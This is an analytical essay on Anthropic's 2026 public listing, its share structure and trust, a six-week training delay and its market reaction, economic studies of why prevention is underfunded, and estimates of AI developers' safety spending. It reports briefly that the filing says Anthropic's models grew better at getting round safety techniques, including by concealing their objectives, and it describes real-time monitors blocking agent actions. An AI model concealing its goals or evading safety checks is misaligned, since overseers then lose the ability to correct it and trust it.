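Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not rank these three, so directors can defend both giving up some profit for safety and seeking a great deal of profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that the duty to balance these interests might lead some investors to value the shares less.

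Anthropic spent about 69,800 words of its IPO filing, or 30%, on risks. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It conceded that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also listed its reputation for safety as a business risk that could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026).

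A company selling shares has good reason to write such warnings whatever its managers believe, since investors can sue if it leaves out a serious risk. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of how worried the managers are. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing mentions harms to the public only where they might also hurt Anthropic, but the filing rules require no more than that.

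The passages on what Anthropic would do are more informative. The company said it might delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use after assessing the model's capabilities, as it had done in April when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought the company was playing down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a delay that no other company had agreed to match.

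### Who can make Anthropic change course

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | None |
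| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

If a fund bought a third of all Class A shares because it wanted Anthropic to release models faster, it would have about 17% of the general vote. The founders could still outvote the fund and all other Class A holders combined, because their share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

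The founders vote on the directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust has five seats, and four trustees held office in late October: Neil Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* says the company does not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. The company wants them to ensure that managers have reason to assess catastrophic risks carefully instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

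Most release decisions fall between ordinary strategy and catastrophe, so the trustees' interventions are hard to predict. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Outside shareholders can't easily defend the trust in court. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement, they must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep holding them throughout the case. At Anthropic's market value, that would mean owning shares worth tens of billions of dollars.

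The structure gives the founders considerable protection from being outvoted or replaced, but they still have a personal interest in the share price. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $23 billion at the first day's closing price. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but the pledge is voluntary, and a higher price would also mean more money for the causes they choose. Employees who own shares have similar reasons to care about the price, so managers who want to keep them have to consider it too.

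### The listing and the training delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83 and closed at $97.17, although the Nasdaq fell 2.3% that day. Any discount for its public benefit duties was therefore too small to stop investors from bidding up the price. It is impossible to tell whether they would have paid more for an ordinary company with the same business.

*Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei promised at the opening ceremony to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe. METR, which evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

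On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and would extend the delay if not satisfied by January. He also said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

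Anthropic also announced that it had already transferred dozens of technical employees to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that most of the first group came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. Even if the delay left some pretraining staff with less to do, that would not explain moving people indefinitely. If the transfers last, they are a clearer change of priorities than the delay, because those people will not be working on new capabilities even after training resumes.

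Investors who wanted faster progress can't have caused the six-week delay. The founders' own beliefs are a plausible explanation, since they have said for years that advanced AI is dangerous and have the votes to act on that belief. But critics had also given them a strong reason to delay. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside the San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing. A few days earlier, the Center for AI Safety had published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Anthropic competes for such researchers and may have preferred a delay to losing more of them. Amodei also asked for new laws in the same post, and lawmakers may take a company more seriously if it has already made a sacrifice.

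In *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, Primack (2026) mentioned a more cynical argument in September, that slowing down would reduce spending on computing power and improve the accounts. This argument fits less well because Anthropic can't cancel most of its large infrastructure contracts, measured by value. It would have to pay for much of the capacity anyway, though it could use the chips to serve customers instead.

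The order of events allows another explanation. In October, when it still had shares to sell, Anthropic appeared unwilling to slow down alone. By the end of November it had raised about $81 billion and had slowed down alone. Managers may have felt free to slow down once they had the money, in which case the need for investors had been holding them back. Or they may have learned something about their models in the meantime. The date of the decision would help distinguish these explanations, but the passage of Amodei's post reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says only that the decision was recent. If Anthropic made it before 19 November, the company did not yet have the money from the listing, which would weaken the first explanation. Bernstein's finding that inventions became less original after companies went public doesn't help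 here, because it covers five years and this episode took eleven days.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that the group's model of AI progress puts the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

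The difference is so large because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas in smaller models and improving existing ones, so the training run that starts in January may use better methods than one that started in November. Amodei was measuring the company's position relative to its competitors, whereas Lifland was estimating when a danger would arrive, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead but barely change Lifland's date.

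Amodei also said Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company maintains it throughout a period of very rapid progress. In that case, the median modeled delay is about two weeks for full automation of AI research and about four weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work.

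These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, they make the delay weaker evidence of what Anthropic would give up for safety. If the delay slows progress very little, managers who cared only moderately about safety could have chosen it too.

### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after the company announced the training delay and closed up $14.57, or 15.9%, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This one-day gain is not enough to show that investors reward caution.

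One day's price change can't support that, and the shares had traded on only six days, too few for a proper event study. Trading had also been turbulent. *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (Randall, 2026) reported that the shares were down about 6.4% before the market opened on the morning after the listing, although there was no news about Anthropic itself. Chip companies were falling for reasons specific to them. A 7% gain could likewise occur without any news about Anthropic.

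Rumours had also spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), on the same Monday the company published four papers of results that one of its models had found on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Some buyers may have been paying for a demonstration of mathematical ability rather than rewarding restraint.

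The size of the gain is another reason for doubt. Randall reported that the company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the first day's close, so a rise of $14.57 a share added nearly $200 billion. Six weeks of revenue at the third quarter's rate is about $8 billion. The delay can explain most of the gain only if it changed investors' view of the distant future, for example by making a disaster or a government shutdown seem less likely. They might equally have inferred that the next model would be very powerful, or that Anthropic was so far ahead that it could wait without losing its lead. More than half of the rise also came after the opening, which is slow for a reaction to this kind of news.

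Investors seemed to react the opposite way earlier, when AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Some investors blamed the prospect of a slowdown, but Primack warned at the time that it was hard to separate that effect from those of oil prices and interest rates. The two reactions also don't necessarily conflict, since investors may dislike a slowdown of the whole industry but not mind a short delay by one company.

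### OpenAI decides not to list

On the day Amodei published his September essay, Fortune ran an interview in which Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. Altman called a listing "ill-advised" at a time of such concern about AI safety.

The safety reason for staying private makes sense. Public shareholders might press for quick returns just when a company needed to hold back a model, and an unlisted company does not have to explain every delay to the market. But Primack reported that OpenAI had already been leaning towards listing in 2027, so the alarm that September probably only reinforced an existing plan. OpenAI was also less ready to be compared with Anthropic. Its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion in July, while Anthropic's was above $65 billion by the end of that month. OpenAI still had to raise money from private investors, so staying private did not free it from investor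 pressure.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing, and Primack suggested that it could also cite safety, by arguing that public companies have to be more open. Both arguments are reasonable. But if safety can justify both listing and not listing, an outsider learns little about either company's motives when it cites safety. Their financial positions and earlier plans are better predictors of what each did.

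### What statements can reveal about motives

Executives tend to give the reason their audience will most readily accept. Altman and Amodei were speaking to employees, regulators and the public as well as investors, and "we are worried about safety" sounds better to most of them than "our accounts are not ready". Anonymous sources can supply the less flattering reason, but they choose what to disclose, and an adviser to a share sale may want investors to hear about an exciting new model. A decision can also have several causes. Amodei may both sincerely fear what the next model could do and know that a delay will help Anthropic keep its researchers.

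Actions are better evidence when they work against the commercial interests the company is supposed to be protecting. Anthropic put revenue at risk when it refused the government's terms, and moving more than 100 people away from building models slows the work its growth depends on. The training delay is harder to judge until January, when the company has promised to check its progress. If Anthropic then extended the delay while a rival pulled ahead and its own shares were falling, investor pressure would look weak. Starting on schedule would be much less informative, since the safety work might really be finished.

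Sharma proposes requiring any executive who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the model is released, and requiring the finance chief to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The aim is to ensure that a company can afford to stop. Such records would also be far more useful to outsiders than a later interview, because managers would have to write them before they knew how the launch or the share price would turn out. The records might stay secret for years, but lawsuits sometimes make such material public, as one did with the testimony about Tesla's staged driving video.

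## Evidence from other fields: why prevention earns little credit

AI developers disclose too little about their safety work for outsiders to see directly whether managers undervalue it. Manufacturers and governments have long had to choose between producing now and preventing trouble later, and researchers have studied their choices. Economists also have a precise account of why a sensible person might neglect the task whose results are harder to see.

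### Two tasks that compete for the same effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard treatment of the multitask problem, uses a dispute about schools as an example. Some reformers wanted to tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores, which they expected would make teachers work harder. Critics expected teachers to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Both sides could be right, because pay affects both how hard people work and which tasks they work on.

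Suppose a research manager at an AI developer divides effort between new capabilities, e1, and safety, e2. Each unit of effort earns a reward of b1 for capabilities and b2 for safety. The reward could be salary, promotion or a larger share of the computing budget. The effort costs the manager

½e1² + ½e2² + k·e1·e2

The first two terms mean that each extra unit of work on a task is more tiring than the last. If k is positive, the third term makes work on either task more costly when the manager is already doing a lot of the other, because both draw on the same time and attention. The manager increases each kind of effort until another unit would cost as much as it earns:

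- For capabilities, b1 = e1 + k·e2.
- For safety, b2 = e2 + k·e1.

The capabilities equation gives e1 = b1 − k·e2. Substituting this into the safety equation and rearranging gives

e2 = (b2 − k·b1) / (1 − k²)

The table shows the results when k is 0.5 and the reward for safety stays at 0.6.

| Reward for capabilities | Effort on capabilities | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
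| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |

When the reward for capabilities rises from 0.6 to 1, safety effort falls by two-thirds, even without a cut to the reward for safety. Total effort rises from 0.80 to 1.07, so the manager looks busier.

The result depends on k. If k were zero, safety effort would stay at 0.6 whatever the company paid for capabilities. If k were −0.5, work on each task would make the other easier, and the same increase in b1 would raise safety effort from 1.2 to about 1.47. Some safety work may be like this. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more accurately pleases customers and makes the model easier to control.

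This version of the model assumes that the manager knows both rewards, chooses once, and earns the same amount for every unit of effort. It also takes the rewards as given. An employer might set them unequally because people dislike bearing risk, which is also why a benchmark's designer should give less weight to noisy scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the employer can't measure a task at all, the only way to encourage it with pay is to reward the competing task less.

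In the example above, suppose the company can measure capabilities perfectly but can't measure safety, and staff do some safety work out of conviction. Under their formula, the best reward for capabilities is then B1 − k·B2, where B1 and B2 are the values to the company of a unit of each kind of effort. If both are worth 1, the company should pay only 0.5 for capabilities. If safety is worth 2, it should offer a flat salary with no extra pay for capabilities.

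An employer that cares about work it can't measure can weaken the incentives for other work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why flat wages are so common. They point to fast-food chains, where managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus based on sales or profit. Franchisees, who bear the loss if their restaurant's reputation declines, paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. So the theory doesn't predict that every company will neglect work it can't measure. Neglect is more likely at an AI developer if investors strongly reward revenue or benchmark scores and the company's leaders can't, or don't want to, shield their staff from that pressure.

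Another remedy is to assign the hard-to-measure tasks to separate workers. In the model, an employer with two identical workers does best by giving one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer that sets up a separate safety team applies this remedy. But someone still has to divide computing power between that team and the others, and if investors judge that person on new capabilities, that person has an incentive to give the safety team too little.

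### How pressure for output conceals its cost

Unlike the people in the multitask model, the managers described in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) don't understand the consequences of their choices. Repenning and Sterman conducted more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors, and used them to model how maintenance, training and other improvement work gets squeezed out.

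When output falls short of a target, managers press people to produce more. Workers first give up breaks and put in overtime. When they have no more time to give, they skip maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises immediately, because machines and procedures don't deteriorate the moment people stop looking after them.

Suppose a worker spends 36 hours a week making parts, at ten an hour, and four hours on maintenance, for a weekly output of 360. If the worker stops doing maintenance, output rises to 400, but the neglected machines then become 2% less productive each month. After five months, weekly output is still 362, but after six it is 354, below where it started. If the worker then goes back to four hours of maintenance, output falls further, to about 319, before the machines begin to recover. A manager who judges by the current month's figures will conclude that maintenance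 lowers output.

The delay also leads managers to blame the wrong thing. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who thinks the staff are lazy and needs six more hours of productive work from each person every week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and four by cutting improvement work. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that the staff had been slacking, crediting extra effort with three times its actual effect. When output drops months later, the manager assumes the staff are slacking again and applies more pressure. Employees make the error harder to correct by hiding their shortcuts, and engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

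Promotions then reinforce the habit, because companies reward the people who rescue late projects, and those people later choose others like themselves. The paper's title, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened," came from an engineer at a car company.

The same paper has good evidence that companies can escape this pattern. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment ran 10% to 15% less of the time. A team there turned a model of the problem into a game that let employees simulate years of neglect or maintenance in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the resulting programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants weren't chosen at random, so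 better managers may account for some of the difference.

At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. Managers persisted because the game had prepared them for the increase. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team spent $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years.

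An AI developer that postpones security work to meet a launch date could fall into the same trap. But a factory's neglected machines eventually reduce its own output, so its managers have a chance to learn. Neglected safety work might cause no accident for years, or cause one that mostly harms other people, so the developer's managers would never see their mistake in the accounts.

### Voters and disaster spending

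Politicians face a similar problem when they decide whether to spend money before or after a flood. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in all 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. It controlled for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide swings between elections, and so tested whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when that county had received unusually large sums.

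Healy and Malhotra found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, which mostly meant direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Doubling relief raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters, had no effect on average. Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented, on average, more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

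Relief spending may win fewer votes than this result suggests. Earlier research cited in the study found that politics rather than need motivated nearly half of the federal emergency agency's relief payments. If administrations sent more money to places that were already turning in their favour, some of the votes credited to relief would have come anyway.

Healy and Malhotra suggest five possible reasons for the difference but didn't test which was correct. Voters may not notice preparedness, may be unable to imagine the damage a flood would have done without it, may care little about the future, or may prefer a cheque of their own to a share in a flood wall. The benefits may also arrive after the president has left office. Better information would help voters notice preparedness and imagine the damage it prevented, but it wouldn't change the minds of those who prefer a cheque.

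More recent research suggests that information is a large part of the problem. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed two large national samples of Americans and found that most preferred prevention to relief, even after hearing arguments for relief and being told that prevention would mean higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention. People can support prevention in a survey without having to pay for it, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures.

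The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Voters read about prevention in a survey question or on a ballot paper just before they choose, but in a presidential election they would have to find out about a county's flood defences for themselves. Politicians may add to the problem. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, which gives them little reason to publicise prevention.

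### How aviation and insurance credit prevention

Commercial aviation found a way to learn from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

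In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report dangerous incidents in confidence. NASA runs it, so the reports don't go directly to the regulator that punishes violations. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA removes identifying details and sends out warnings about the hazards it finds. Because the reports record when a near miss happened and what caused it, an airline that changes a confusing procedure can point to the incidents the change was meant to prevent.

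The number of reports is still a poor measure of safety, because it rises when people report more honestly as well as when flying becomes more dangerous. If airlines paid managers for having fewer reports, the number would fall even if flying became no safer, which is another form of the multitask problem.

Insurers can put a price on prevention. If a company has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, an insurer has to charge at least $10 million a year to cover it. A safeguard that halves the risk could therefore cut the premium by about $5 million a year, even in years when no accident would have happened anyway. The company gets the discount only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard exists and works.

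*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurers did reduce harm. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Operators must belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses the inspections to help set premiums. Studies of environmental damage have also found that compulsory insurance can improve companies' behaviour.

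Insurance has a mixed record, however. Three Mile Island's operator was insured against claims from the public when the accident happened. Insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else will pay, and insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers. The federal programmes that back insurance for terrorism and nuclear accidents charge essentially flat rates, so a more careful company gets no discount.

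Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that would hurt people other than the developer's customers. These are also the hardest risks to price, because AI has no long record of such accidents. The paper concludes that suitable insurance for them probably won't emerge unless governments require it.

### When customers pay for safety

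For more ordinary failures, customers can make prevention profitable without insurers or regulators. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that sells access to one AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer questions about cancelled bookings. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation, so it will pay more for a safer model. This gives the developer a reason to improve safety, even though Tsoy assumes that the developer bears none of the accident costs.

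The agencies can also pay for additional safety training of their own. In the model, each one aims for a level of training data equal to

(β·b·A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is how costly accidents are when training is inadequate, A is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of data, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 1, making accidents four times as costly doubles the amount of safety training. If the developer has already done some of this training, the agencies do less themselves, but the total never falls as a result.

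Competition among the agencies generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each hopes to take business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because it has to pay for safety training before it negotiates fees and then gets only part of the benefit. For example, suppose $6 million of training would save ten agencies $1 million each, and they have no other way to prevent those losses. The training is worth doing, but if negotiation gives the developer half of the savings, it receives $5 million and loses $1 million overall.

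Tsoy's argument is theoretical and covers only one developer, although customers can switch to another. It also leaves out catastrophes, and its main measure of welfare excludes harm to consumers. Customers will pay to stop a chatbot from inventing a refund policy, because they lose money when it does, but they have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital.

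### Benefits that go to competitors

Safety research might be scarce even if everyone could see exactly what it achieved. Suppose a new method of detecting deception in AI models would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but if all five can copy the method, a developer that pays for it alone loses $6 million. Better publicity would not change this. To get the method funded, the developers would have to share the cost, or someone else, such as a government, would have to pay.

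Trout argues that much safety research fits this description. It produces ideas that are easy to copy, and most of the cost comes before anyone knows whether they work. Some experts want deep changes in how developers build AI, which would need more of this exploratory research than gradual improvements to existing methods would. Developers also share a reputation. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators realised that one company's accident could turn the public against them all. A careful company therefore also protects its careless rivals, who pay nothing for that protection.

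One problem with this explanation is that rivals can copy new capabilities too. Spillovers alone would lead to too little AI research of every kind, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's enormous spending. They can explain why safety in particular is neglected only if its benefits spread more widely than those of capabilities, or give the first developer less of an advantage. Both are plausible. A developer that is first with a better coding model can win customers before rivals catch up, so it has good reason to keep its methods secret. It has less reason to hide a safety method, since an accident at a rival could damage its own business.

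### What each explanation predicts

Under all the explanations, we would expect developers to fund fixes for frequent mistakes that customers notice, and to neglect preventing rare disasters that would mainly hurt the public. Safety work is more useful for telling the explanations apart when its results are hidden but its benefits are private, or when its results are clear but competitors can copy them.

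| Kind of safety work | If the main problem is that results are hard to see | If the main problem is that competitors benefit | If customers' losses decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a model's frequent errors | Well funded | Well funded | Well funded |
| Protecting a company's own models from theft | Poorly funded | Well funded | Poorly funded unless customers would also suffer |
| Developing general methods that clearly work and are easy to copy | Well funded | Poorly funded | Funded as far as they reduce customers' losses |
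| Preventing rare disasters that would mainly hurt the public | Poorly funded | Poorly funded | Poorly funded |

Prevention can be visible to some people but not to others. A security team may have a detailed record of attacks it has blocked, which its managers can read but investors can't. If such a team is well funded, its managers may be funding it because they know what it has prevented, and investors' ignorance may matter less than critics suppose.

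Market structure offers another test. A developer with half the market gets more of the benefit of general safety research than one with a tenth, so if spillovers are the main problem, developers with larger shares should do more of that research. If the problem is visibility, the number of competitors should matter much less. Evidence from pollution control is inconclusive. An early study that Trout cites found more investment in controls where a few companies dominated an industry, but later work contradicted it.

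If Repenning and Sterman are right, managers under pressure will cut safety work shortly before a launch, including work that would soon save their own company money, and will be slow to restore it afterwards. Spillovers and customers' losses would not explain why a company gave up work that was in its own interest. Dated records of staff assignments would show whether managers follow this pattern.

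Aviation's reporting system publishes near misses, and governments could create a sharper test by requiring AI developers to do the same. Publication would make prevention more visible, but it would also let competitors learn from it. If developers then spent more on finding dangerous faults, lack of visibility was probably the larger obstacle. If they spent less, they may have been avoiding embarrassment, or they may have decided to rely on what their rivals found.

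## Counts: how much AI developers spend on safety

No frontier AI developer fully discloses what it spends on safety. Companies, former employees, researchers and campaigners have each counted parts of this spending, using different definitions. Computing power is the best place to start because Anthropic has disclosed a figure for the share it uses for safety work.

### Anthropic's figure for one week

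Anthropic estimates that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12% among research tasks done by AI systems, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. It excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute used to run its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for misuse. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage does not directly measure effort.

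Anthropic chose to report compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. An auditor could check which chips ran which jobs. Anthropic produced this first figure itself but plans to give independent evaluators enough access to verify later ones.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If half to three-quarters of that went to research and development, the 6% of research and development compute used for safety research cost roughly $300 million to $450 million. Measured by cost, the company's safety research may now use about as much compute in three months as the whole company did in 2023, despite its small share.

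Some safety work takes place outside research. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that AI agents made in August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 20,000 actions (0.002%). A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read the 50 or so with the highest priority. These figures show how much monitoring the company does but not what it costs.

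OpenAI announced in August 2026, when it also paused some frontier training, that monitoring other work takes about 20% extra compute, as Constantin reported. Comparing this overhead with Anthropic's 6% would be misleading, because the 6% is for research. Google DeepMind appears to have published neither kind of figure.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new safety research team called "Superalignment", to be used over four years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which had the same four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

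That was a smaller commitment than 20% of all future compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured enough compute for 100 units of work over four years, or 25 a year, and gave the team its 20 units at a rate of five a year. If the company's total use tripled every year, from 25 units to 75, 225 and 675, the team's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth. OpenAI would have kept its promise while giving the team 2% of the compute it used over the four years. Tripling is realistic, since You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year.

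In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never come close to receiving 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with its work said managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. They also said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%, or whether the team would get equal amounts each year or most of the compute at the end. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI has never published the allocation, so the size of the shortfall is unknown.

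By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that month, and OpenAI had moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. He said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including security and monitoring.

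Leike had just left after a dispute, but he was in a position to know what his team received, and Fortune's sources supported him on that point. His remark about products is close to the claim that impressive capabilities crowd out safety. It doesn't show whether investors were responsible, because customers and the company's own ambitions could also have made products the priority.

Leike joined Anthropic later that month to lead similar research. OpenAI now spends heavily on monitoring, one of the areas he had named, but it does not appear to have publicly promised a fixed share for safety research again. Like Anthropic's pause commitment, the 2023 pledge had no outside sponsor who could insist that the company keep it.

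### Staff, papers and grants

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was his own count, made after he left, and it excluded people working on the safety of current products. By comparison, the second group of staff that Anthropic began moving to safety and security work in November 2026 had more than 100 people.

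Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide, including about 600 in technical research. McAleese added up estimates for individual organisations, so the total depends on which organisations count as doing safety work and on guesses about the size of company teams.

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University used software to classify research papers by topic. It found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, although the yearly number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over that time. Universities write most AI papers, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about developers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January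 2022 and July 2024. A paper may represent a month of work or two years of it, and companies keep some safety research secret so that attackers can't use it.

Grants are the easiest spending to count, but they are small. In early 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million, about 0.02% of its 2025 costs, to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to award about $40 million. That is roughly a tenth of the cost of the compute that Anthropic's safety research may now use each quarter.

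### Report cards

Some organisations rate companies' safety efforts instead of counting what they spend. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies using public evidence and their survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

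SaferAI, a French organisation, rates how well companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic first that month, but it placed Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. These grades depend on what the raters look for, and much of what they examine is published policy. A company can raise its grade by disclosing more without spending more on safety, so the ratings are weak evidence about budgets.

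### Work that counts as both safety and product

The counts differ mainly because developers often do the same work for both safety and product quality. The best-known example is training on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones people preferred. Safety researchers helped develop the method because they wanted AI systems to do what people intended.

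The method also made better products. In a 2022 study of its InstructGPT models, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI later used the same approach to build ChatGPT. Counting all of this work as safety spending would include a major part of developing the company's most successful product, while counting it as product development would leave out one of the best-known results of safety research.

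Suppose a developer uses 6 units of compute on work that only improves safety, 15 on work that also improves the product, and 79 on everything else. Safety's share of its compute is 6% if it leaves out the mixed work, 21% if it counts all of it, and 13.5% if it counts half. Anthropic left out the mixed work, which makes its estimate more credible, because a company that only wanted to look careful would have included it.

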